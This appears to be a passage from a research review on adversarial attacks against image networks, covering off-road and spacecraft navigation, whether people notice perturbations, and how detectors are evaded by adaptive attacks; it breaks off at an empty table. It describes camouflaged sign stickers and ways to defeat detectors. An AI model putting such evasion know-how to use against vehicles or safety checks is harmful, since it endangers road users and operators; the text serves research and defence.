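Researchers have tested far fewer attacks on natural ground than on roads. A vehicle in a forest has no lane lines to follow, and it is less clear which ground it can cross. That depends on the ground's shape, stiffness, friction and grain, as *RoadRunner* (2024) explains, and on the vehicle. A network might correctly label a surface "grass" when nothing in its input shows that the soil underneath is too soft for a heavy truck.

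In *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024) combined two collections of off-road images, 1,442 in all, and trained two segmentation networks to label ten classes. Both networks had a mean intersection over union of 0.69 on unaltered validation images. The table shows their scores on test images altered by projected gradient descent, under L2 and L∞ budgets.

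| Network | Training | Under L2 attack | Under L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| U-Net | Adversarial, L2 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| U-Net | Adversarial, L∞ | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| LinkNet | Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LinkNet | Adversarial, L2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| LinkNet | Adversarial, L∞ | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The attacks clearly damaged the ordinary U-Net's maps, but some other results are odd. A U-Net trained on L2 attacks scored higher under attack than the ordinary U-Net did on unaltered validation images. LinkNet resisted L∞ attacks best after training on L2 attacks, while training on L∞ attacks did not help at all. The test set had only 288 images, and the attacks may not have found the most damaging perturbations allowed.

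Deoli and colleagues warn that the scores are misleading. The maps often looked worse than their scores, and the U-Net trained on L2 attacks still separated surface types poorly. They also tried Ilyas and colleagues' method for removing fragile features from the training images. Networks trained on the resulting images scored only 0.57 to 0.60 on the original validation images and captured terrain details poorly. They suggest that they had too few images and that off-road classes are too ambiguous.

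All these attacks changed stored images, not forest tracks. The researchers plan to apply the work to an autonomous Unimog, an off-road truck that can use surface labels to adjust its traction. An attack that made mud look like gravel could make the truck suddenly change speed, but the study did not test this on the truck.

Planetary rovers use terrain labels in a similar way. *Towards Safer Planetary Exploration* (2024) describes a network that divides images of Mars into soil, bedrock, sand and big rocks, of which sand and big rocks are the most hazardous. The software converts the labels into a map that assigns a penalty to crossing each area. If the network mistook sand for bedrock, the route planner might send the rover into sand. The paper covers ordinary navigation rather than adversarial examples, and its training images are synthetic.

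A lander can use craters as landmarks. In *Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation* (2026), a network finds craters in simulated images of the Moon, and software matches them to craters in a database. A filter then combines the matches with the spacecraft's predicted motion to estimate its position and speed. Missed craters and false matches affect that estimate, so an attack on the network could also affect navigation. The simulations do not include such an attack.

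Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, simulated an attack using footage from the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. They wrote malware that added random noise to each frame before a network searched it for craters. The network identified unsafe landing spots with over 50 percent confidence before the attack, but couldn't find the craters afterwards.

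The experiment is weak evidence about adversarial examples. The noise was random rather than computed to mislead the network, and the network was a stand-in for the rover's actual landing system. The attack also required malware on the spacecraft. As Thummala and colleagues point out, attackers who can command a spacecraft are unlikely to bother with subtle changes to its images, because they could alter or delete the network. The paper also suggests that someone without access to a rocket's software could alter the visual markers on the ship where the rocket lands, but the researchers did not test this.

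## Why people miss the perturbations, and when they notice them

A person who notices an alteration can peel a sticker off a sign, check an odd label against a map or take over the steering. But people often don't notice anything wrong, because the change is too faint to see, looks like ordinary noise or weather, or is in plain view but gives no one a reason to think it affects a machine.

### Changes too faint to see

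People can't see some perturbations because they are too small to display. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the change in the well-known panda picture is smaller than one brightness step, so an ordinary image file can't store it and a monitor can't show it.

Even when a monitor can display a perturbation, viewers may miss it because people see sharply only in about the central 5 degrees of their visual field, and sharpness falls off steadily farther out. In an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, each picture was 14.2 degrees wide, so a viewer could see only about a tenth of it sharply at any moment. A network receives every pixel equally sharply, including fine speckle in the corners.

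McNeal and Ratan Murty found in a pilot test that noise with an L2 size of 5 was too faint for people to detect. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, this noise changes each value by about 3.3 brightness steps.

People's failure to notice such faint changes may reveal little about how they recognise objects. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argue that the eye may not pass on the information that the network uses. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reply that eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, because some attacks change an object's colours or pose in ways anyone can see, yet only the network gets the object wrong.

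### Changes that look like noise or weather

Larger perturbations appear as grain or faint swirls. People who see them usually still name the object correctly, because the original picture is a much stronger signal than the perturbation. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, call the picture the predominant signal and the perturbation the subordinate signal. In their account, people ordinarily answer according to the predominant signal, while the network answers according to the subordinate one. Ignoring grain is also sensible, since a grainy photograph of a bear almost always shows a bear.

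Attackers can also make the perturbation look as if it has an everyday cause. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes attacks on traffic signs that imitate rust, snow, lighting and shadows, all of which drivers see on real signs. The computed fog on satellite images works the same way. Attackers can even make the perturbation look like a flaw in the lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes dots stuck to a camera that are almost unnoticeable in its pictures unless the viewer knows what to look for. The paper illustrates this with an example picture, which is weaker evidence than a test on viewers.

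### Plain patterns with an unexpected effect

People can see a black rectangle on a stop sign but may not recognize it as an attack. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes an attack that places plain black or white stickers at the same position on every sign. Other attackers generate patches that resemble common graffiti. Without knowing the network's weights, a passer-by has no reason to think a computed sticker is more dangerous than one left by a vandal.

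People can recognize some visible patterns as the object the classifier reports. For example, Zhou and Firestone remark that the patch that made a classifier report a toaster looks quite like a toaster.

Asking people whether someone has altered a picture is a good test for faint changes but a poor one for stickers and graffiti, because a driver can see a sticker on a sign without realizing that it might make a car misread the sign. For such patterns, it is more useful to ask whether the object looks ordinary and whether people can predict how the network will classify it.

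### How often warned viewers spot faint perturbations

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online, showed each of them 50 pictures of birds, and asked whether each picture was perturbed. The pictures came in ten sets, each with an unaltered photograph and four versions of it altered within limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The researchers had told participants what to look for, with one example at 8/255 and another at 1/255 to show how difficult the task could be.

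Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, which were 1/255. They noticed perturbations of 4/255 and above more than half the time, and over 80 percent of those at 8/255. But an attacker doesn't need such large changes to fool an unprotected network. On the same collection of bird pictures, an ordinary ResNet50 classified 73.7 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 0.15 percent after an attack with a budget of 1/255. The accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet121 fell from 76.9 to 0.05 percent.

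Redgrave and Czajka conclude that faint attacks are more dangerous than strong ones when a person supervises the network. Operators can work out why the network failed when they see speckle all over a picture, even without special training, but not when the picture looks normal.

The detection rates are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which is how often people called an unaltered picture perturbed. Redgrave and Czajka plot this rate on a graph but do not state the figure. Someone who called every picture perturbed would catch every perturbation and be right 80 percent of the time, because 40 of the survey's 50 pictures were perturbed. If participants had raised false alarms on 20 percent of the unaltered pictures, for example, spotting 25 percent of the faintest perturbations would show almost no ability to see them.

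The survey probably overstates how often people would notice speckle in ordinary life. Participants had been warned, and because they saw the same bird in five versions, they could compare a suspicious picture with a cleaner one they remembered. An analyst who receives a single satellite image has no other version to compare it with.

But even warned viewers can do much worse. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks on models that describe images in words. Participants sorted 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures into "perturbed" and "clean". They identified 42 percent of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255, and 27.4 percent at 8/255. They also made more mistakes on the clean pictures at the smaller budget.

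The gap between 27 percent and over 80 percent at the same budget has several possible causes. The studies used different pictures and instructions. They also altered different shares of the pictures, 50 percent in one and 80 percent in the other, which affects how readily people answer "perturbed". The kind of attack matters too. In a second test, ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks with the same budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84 percent of the pictures from one attack, 54 percent from another, and about 30 percent from each of the other two.

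The researchers had told these participants that half of the pictures were perturbed, although all of them were. Everyone had to pick exactly half, so the four rates must average 50 percent regardless of what people could see. The rates show which attacks are more visible, but not how often people would notice them. They also show that an L∞ budget is only a rough guide to visibility, since it ignores how the changes are arranged.

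### Recoloured and regenerated pictures

Some attacks don't limit how much the pixels can change. Instead, they recolour parts of a photograph or rebuild it with a diffusion model, and rely on the result looking natural. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six such attacks on 346 people. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and find the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs.

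| Attack | Method | Success against the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

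Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as unnoticeable only if they had evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures were within 0.2 points of each other. Merely finding no difference wasn't enough, because a small or careless study might miss one. All of the attacks failed this test, with gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points, although earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible.

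AdvPP and ACA also made people trust the real photographs less. Participants in those two tests took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others, apparently because they had to examine every picture more closely.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the network does not correlate with how hard it is to notice. But their figures suggest a rough trade-off, since ranking the six attacks by success and by the gap in ratings gives a correlation of about 0.7. Six attacks are too few to settle the matter. The network was also adversarially trained, so fooling it may have required more obvious changes than fooling an ordinary network would.

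Automatic measures of image quality couldn't replace the human ratings. Natural Color Fool ranked first on those measures combined, although people found it the easiest to notice.

### Patches and altered road signs

Patches are usually conspicuous, but *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that chooses a patch's position and colours so that it blends into the picture. In its user study, 28 people with machine-learning backgrounds looked at pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered, and said whether the first, the second, both or neither looked altered. They correctly picked the altered picture 4.2 percent of the time for the new patches and 94.5 percent for an older kind. Most of the participants already knew about adversarial examples, so inexperience doesn't explain the low figure. But they saw the pictures on a screen, and a patch that faint might stop working once printed and photographed.

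Few studies test whether people notice altered road signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a survey of 121 people who looked at ordinary and altered signs. The survey asked them to identify each sign and say whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. The researchers did not ask whether a sign looked adversarial or malicious, because the question would have made people suspicious.

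When an image altered by one older attack contained the word "STOP", 68 percent of participants identified it as a stop sign. The researchers infer that people recognise traffic signs mainly by their text. If so, an attacker could change much of a sign's appearance without confusing most drivers, as long as the word stays legible. But about a third of participants did not see a stop sign, so it is doubtful that the altered image still counts as an image of one.

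Even this survey showed participants images instead of signs beside a road. Drivers see each sign for only a few seconds while watching traffic, so they may miss alterations that a survey participant would notice. But a local resident who passes the same sign every day might notice a new sticker immediately. It is plausible that people would ignore graffiti-like stickers and dirty road patches, but this claim depends on arguments about what people are used to seeing.

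### Perturbations in a brief glimpse

People who don't notice a perturbation, or dismiss it as noise, may still respond to it slightly. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people. They computed perturbations on ten convolutional networks at once to make them more likely to affect people too. In front of each network they added a layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. Each pixel could change by at most 32 brightness steps, which was enough for people to see the perturbation but too little to change what the picture showed.

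Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. With so little time, people made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small influence could show up in their answers.

A perturbation might cause mistakes just by degrading the picture. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture, which kept the amount and texture of the noise but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5 percent of pictures, while the aligned ones succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time.

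Most participants were less accurate with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones (22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables). Veerabadran and colleagues estimate that the aligned perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. Their experiment has the same design and the same numbers of participants as this one, so the two papers probably describe a single experiment.

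In another version, neither answer was right. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, they chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance. This is better evidence of a shared response than the extra mistakes, because poor picture quality alone wouldn't favour "dog" over "cat".

Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. They checked this in an email survey of 13 people, using one picture of a spider that people often mistook for a snake when they saw it briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people the cat and dog test without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5 percent with the aligned perturbations and 8.9 percent with the flipped ones. A small effect remained, but the researchers caution that such a large perturbation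 may simply have covered parts of the picture that people need to tell a cat from a dog.

### A small bias with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether much smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps, influenced people's choices. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted. For example, participants might see two nearly identical omelettes and have to say which looked more like a cat. Both versions had the same obvious content, so participants couldn't use it to choose between them.

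They ran three such experiments, each with just under 400 people. The bias in the table is how far participants' choices exceeded the 50 percent expected from guessing. It is averaged over all four budgets and given as a 95 percent confidence interval. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, is the average bias divided by the spread between participants, and a value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

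| Versions of the photograph | Average bias | Cohen's d at 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbed towards its own class, one away from it | 3–5 points | 0.18 |
| One perturbed towards a wrong class, one with the same perturbation mirrored | 5–7 points | 0.20 |
| Each perturbed towards a different wrong class | 5–7 points | 0.18 |

Each experiment has a weakness that another makes up for. A perturbation that makes a cat more cat-like might just sharpen the picture. The mirrored perturbation rules that out, but it might be less noticeable than the original, so people could be choosing the more distorted picture. In the last experiment, participants saw the same pair with different questions, and their choices changed with the question. A general preference for sharper or more distorted pictures can't explain that, although some participants may have been confused when asked which omelette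 looked more like a cat.

The perturbations do influence people, but only slightly. In the last experiment, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52 percent of the time at a budget of two steps. A network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3 percent of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were coin tosses, these figures would mean it determined about 4 choices in 100 for people and about 71 in 100 for the network. People also made few mistakes when naming what a single picture showed, even at 16 steps.

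In another experiment, participants compared perturbations from a convolutional network with perturbations from a network built on attention, the mechanism used in vision transformers. They chose the attention network's version as the better match for the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Its perturbations followed object edges more closely, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks share a sensitivity to subtle regularities in natural images, rather than similar wiring. This fits the view that some fragile features are real patterns in photographs that networks rely on heavily, even though people register them only faintly.

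Both teams raise the possibility that someone could use such perturbations to influence people, for instance by making a politician's photograph look less trustworthy, but neither tested this. A two-point bias in a forced choice between two pictures is a much smaller effect than a change in someone's opinion, though it could matter more across millions of viewers.

### Perturbations that change what people see

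Perturbations have a much larger effect on people when they come from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations using an ordinary ResNet50 and three adversarially trained versions of it. They showed the altered pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each, without the interrupting flashes that Elsayed and colleagues had used. Participants then chose one of nine kinds of animal.

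The largest perturbation allowed in the main tests had an L2 size of 30. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, it would change each colour value by about 20 brightness steps. Two photographs in the collection were typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise the animal under random noise of size 30.

Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people at any of these sizes. With perturbations from the best robust network, about 90 percent of answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbations were designed to suggest a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on perturbation size, had almost no effect.

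Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to these results, so they did not depend on a quick glimpse. People were still less sensitive than the robust networks, and typically needed a perturbation about twice as large for the same effect.

The altered pictures may not be adversarial examples. The usual definition requires the true content to stay the same, and that content may have changed if nine out of ten answers no longer name the original animal. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise instead of a photograph, people saw the target animal 70 percent of the time, which suggests that the perturbation adds a recognisable animal to the image instead of secretly disturbing the viewer's judgement. An attacker couldn't use it to fool a network while a supervisor still sees the original scene.

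The experiment shows that limiting a perturbation's size doesn't always preserve a picture's meaning. Noise of size 30 is harmless in almost every direction, but a robust network can be used to find directions in which noise of that size turns a dog into a frog. Elsayed and colleagues, using ordinary networks and up to 32 steps per value, had raised people's error rate by only a few points. The two results therefore probably differ more because of the networks that guided the perturbations than because of the perturbations' size.

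### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could predict a neural network's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some images, and asked them to guess its answers from a list. In one version, they instead asked people what each image showed. The eight experiments had about 200 participants each, except for one with 400.

For each experiment, the original researchers counted how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the same data and calculated the average share of images on which people and the machine agreed.

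| Images | Answers offered | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Computed patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Computed patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Computed patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
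| Patterns like television static | Eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch in one corner | Machine's label and a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | Machine's label and a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two ways of counting give very different impressions. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on only two of 48 images counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would have scored 45 percent on this measure. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on half of the images. People did agree with the machine more often than chance would predict, but the agreement was weak in several of the experiments and came largely from a minority of the images, such as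 a pattern that the machine called a chain-link fence and that looked like one.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude clues such as colour to rule out unlikely answers. In a new experiment, they asked people to choose among four labels for each of ten of the patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8 percent of the time. When the wrong labels also matched the image's obvious features, that fell to 28.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. For example, the machine, choosing from 1,000 labels, labelled an orange curve a volcano with over 99 percent confidence, but the curve could just as well be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp.

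Four more experiments showed that the result depends heavily on the choice of images. People chose the network's label well above chance for the most recognisable patterns for each label, but below chance for the least recognisable ones, though the network's confidence was the same for both. On new static patterns computed against two networks, people did no better than guessing on any image. Patterns that fooled ten networks at once were no easier for people to interpret. Two networks agreed on the label more than 90 percent of the time, whereas a network and a person agreed about 10 percent of the time.

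This criticism is convincing for the computed patterns, which were never pictures of anything. The five new experiments did not repeat the tests with altered photographs and objects, where Zhou and Firestone found average agreement of 73.5 and 59.6 percent. Participants in those tests also chose between the machine's label and a random one, so better-matched wrong answers might have lowered their scores too. The corner patches are a special case because, as their inventors noted, some look like miniature versions of the target object.

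Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda. They suggest that a pattern will tend to resemble its target if it is visible to people and works on different networks and from different views, which are roughly the properties a physical attack needs. If they are right, an inspector who knows the likely wrong answers, such as other speed limits, might sometimes guess what an odd pattern is for, but a driver who has never heard of adversarial examples wouldn't be looking for one.

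### Why people are harder to fool

None of these experiments shows that people and networks see in the same way. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons generally found systematic differences, whether or not viewers had limited time. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several causes. People learn from far richer experience than a collection of labelled photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming things, and perceive a scene as separate objects in three dimensions. The visual part of the brain also has many feedback connections, whereas most image networks pass information in one direction only. They cite studies in which adding some of these properties made networks more robust.

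Elsayed and colleagues also considered feedback as an explanation, because their perturbations worked best when people had too little time to use it. But they also suggest that people may be highly vulnerable too, though not to perturbations computed on networks without feedback.

Current experiments can't rule out that perturbations computed for human vision might fool people much more effectively, because nobody can run backpropagation through a person's brain. Every perturbation in these studies was a transfer attack, made on a network and then tried on people. Weak transfer therefore shows only that people resist the perturbations that fool today's networks. Gaziv and colleagues treat their own figures as lower limits, and expect that networks that match human vision more closely would reveal more changes to which people are sensitive.

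## How well software can detect adversarial inputs

An adversarial-input detector measures properties of an image, or of the activity it causes inside a network, and turns them into a suspicion score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can reject the input, ask a person to check it or switch to a more cautious mode.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, and a perfect detector gives 100 percent.

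### What detectors look for

Many detectors compute statistics of the image or of the network's internal activity, assuming that a perturbation pushes these statistics outside their normal range. For example, a detector can store the activity that training images of each class produce in a late layer. When the network labels a new image "truck", the detector checks whether the image's activity resembles the activity stored for trucks. Low confidence can also serve as an alarm, though an attacker can easily avoid triggering it. A detector that reads internal activity usually works with only one network. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that replacing the network can change both the number of values the detector receives and their distribution.

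Other researchers train a second classifier on ordinary images and adversarial examples, and it learns the differences itself. This works only if future attacks resemble the ones in the training set.

A detector can also simplify the image, for instance by blurring it or reducing its colours, and check whether the network's answer changes. This assumes that a real truck still looks like a truck afterwards, while a finely tuned perturbation stops working. Suppose the software reduces 256 brightness levels to eight, each covering 32 of the original steps. A change of four steps then leaves about seven in eight pixel values at the same level, so most of the perturbation disappears. But the remaining values jump by a whole level, which makes those changes larger.

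Patch detectors look for a confined area that is unusually detailed or causes unusually strong activity in the network, and then cover it. Consistency checks compare results from several cameras, sensors, networks or moments in time, on the assumption that an attacker can't make them all wrong in the same way.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All these assumptions describe attacks made without the detector in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for an image that the network misreads and the detector accepts. If the detector's score changes smoothly with the pixels, the attacker can use gradients to guide this search, as in an ordinary attack. Fewer images meet both conditions, so the attacker may need a larger perturbation.

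Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: those who didn't know there was a detector, those who knew the method but not the detector's weights, and those who knew everything about it. Six of the methods performed much worse than their inventors had believed, even against attackers who didn't know about the detector, because the inventors had tested them on weaker attacks. One detector that used the network's internal activity caught 99 percent of simple attacks, but when tested against a stronger attack, it caught 81 percent and wrongly flagged 28 percent of ordinary images.

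The table shows results for five of the methods on handwritten digits.

| Method | Attacks caught or corrected when the attacker ignored the method | Average L2 size of the perturbation in an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.05 |
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained on altered images | 98% | 2.31 |
| Blurring before classification | 80% | 2.05 |
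| Comparing internal activity with training images | No rate given | 3.81 |
| Comparing answers while randomly switching off parts of the network | 75% | 3.68 |

The two methods that added a trained class or network caught almost every attack that wasn't designed to evade them, but attacks adapted to evade them succeeded every time with only slightly larger perturbations. Attackers who didn't know the detector's weights did nearly as well. When they trained their own copy of the extra-class classifier on different images, 98 percent of the examples that fooled the copy also fooled the original.

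Randomly switching off parts of the network was the most effective method overall. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it forced attackers to use a perturbation about five times as large. That perturbation had an L2 size of 1.1, or about five brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly. Carlini and Wagner call it imperceptible, but they show example pictures instead of testing viewers.

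Their tests of this method also show how easily a researcher can overestimate a detector. The detector still caught 60 percent of the altered images in their first adaptive attack. They then replaced the attack's objective, which they found was badly suited to gradient search, and the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time.

### A supposed mark of adversarial examples

One of the ten methods used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of standard patterns, ranked by how much they vary across a collection. Adversarial digits contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than ordinary digits, and this seemed to be a general feature of adversarial examples.

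Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to how the digits had been prepared. Each digit sits in the middle of a 28-by-28 grid, so pixels near the border are almost always completely black. The lowest-ranked patterns consist mainly of those border pixels. Ordinary attacks brighten the border slightly because nothing prevents it, but an attacker could leave it unchanged. Photographs in CIFAR-10 have no blank border, and the researchers found no detectable difference between altered and ordinary ones.

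The method that compared internal activity with training images also failed on CIFAR-10. In 80 percent of cases, the adversarial version resembled training images of the wrong class more closely than the original photograph resembled those of the correct class. A statistical test given 10,000 altered photographs couldn't distinguish them from ordinary ones.

Of the ten detection methods, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. Such a property may still exist, but these results show that a difference found in one image collection, with one kind of attack, is poor evidence for it.

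### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector can use it to build a robust classifier, though an extremely slow one, for perturbations half as large. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to flag an adversarial input and doesn't have to identify what it shows.

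Let $D$ be a network combined with a detector, so that it either labels an image or rejects it. $D$ is robust for an image $x$ at distance ε if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within ε of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Requiring $D$ to label $x$ correctly rules out a detector that rejects everything.

The new classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$, which may have been altered, and follows three rules:

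1. If $D$ accepts $\hat{x}$, return the label that $D$ gives it.
2. If $D$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search all the images within ε/2 of it for any image that $D$ accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose $D$ is robust for $x$ at distance ε, and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most ε/2 to get $\hat{x}$. If $D$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label it assigns must be right, because $\hat{x}$ is within ε of $x$.

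If $D$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find something, because the original $x$ is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and $D$ accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image first. Call that image $x'$. The triangle inequality says that going from $x$ to $x'$ directly can't be longer than going by way of $\hat{x}$:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

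So $x'$ is also within ε of $x$, and any label $D$ gives $x'$ must be right. The new classifier therefore returns the right label in both cases.

For example, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 might raise a pixel value from 100 to 104, and a detector that is robust at 8/255 might reject the resulting image. The search can then set that value anywhere from 100 to 108. The same limits apply to every other value, so every value in the image it finds is within eight steps of the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance. If the attacker could move the value by five steps, to 105, the argument would fail for two reasons. The search could not reach the original, and it could end up nine steps from the original, where the detector might accept a wrong label.

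The proof applies to each image separately. A detector that is robust for 90 percent of images at 8/255 therefore gives a classifier that is robust for at least 90 percent at 4/255.

Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image if the classifier gives a different label to some other image within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to ε, the midpoint between $x$ and the altered image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so the detector accepts the altered image only if the classifier labels it correctly too. The detector also rejects some unaltered images, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

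### What the slow search leaves open

Nobody could check every altered version of an image to find the adversarial ones that a detector accepts. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and each can take up to nine levels if it may change by at most four brightness steps in either direction. That allows up to $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be faster, but it might miss every adversarial image that the detector accepts.

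The proof therefore allows for a fast, robust detector even if no equally robust classifier is fast enough to use. It doesn't provide a way to turn a working detector into a practical classifier.

Tramèr argues that the result is still a useful check on published claims. The constructed classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100 percent robust accuracy on the training images, but accuracy is much lower on new ones. A detector with 90 percent robust accuracy at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a classifier with 90 percent at 4/255, where the best classifier at the time reached about 79 percent.

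The results reported for 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. One CIFAR-10 detector's reported error rates amounted to at least 75 percent robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30 percent. Another detector was reported to resist changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed changes that large could often replace one digit with another.

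Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the best known, but for three of the 12 detectors the margin was under ten percentage points. The calculation errs in the detectors' favour by adding error rates that may count the same image twice, which would understate the implied robustness. Most of the 14 detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack, which is the most likely reason for their implausible scores.

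The theorem doesn't apply to adversarial patches because researchers usually measure a patch by the area it covers, and this measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For example, a small patch in the left corner and another in the right corner together change an image more than any single small patch could. Patch detectors might therefore do better than the theorem would suggest.

### Two detectors from late 2026

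Researchers now more often test their own detectors with adaptive attacks. *USAD* (2026), for example, describes a statistical detector and tests it against an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector built on a network that matches images with text. The detector measures how well an image fits 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, plants and other subjects, then shifts, blurs or recolours the image slightly and checks whether the pattern of matches stays the same. With one version of the network, the AUC was between 97 and 99.9 percent on ordinary attacks, but between 77 and 86 percent on attacks designed with the detector in mind. Older methods in the same comparison scored between 62 and 78 percent.

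The detector also has to process four versions of every image, which takes about 30 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, so it can check about 34 images per second. A vehicle with three cameras, each recording 20 frames per second, would produce 60 images per second. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list real-time speed, low resource use and the ability to adapt to new threats among the requirements for a defence in an autonomous system.

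In November 2026, the same two researchers described a detector that consists of a second classifier, called a verifier. They start the verifier as a copy of the original classifier and train it on images designed to fool both networks. The detector rejects an image if the verifier assigns a low probability to the original classifier's answer. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports how often an adaptive attack with a budget of 8/255 got past five detectors, with false alarms on about 5 percent of ordinary images.

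| What the detector uses | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | Larger photographs (STL-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
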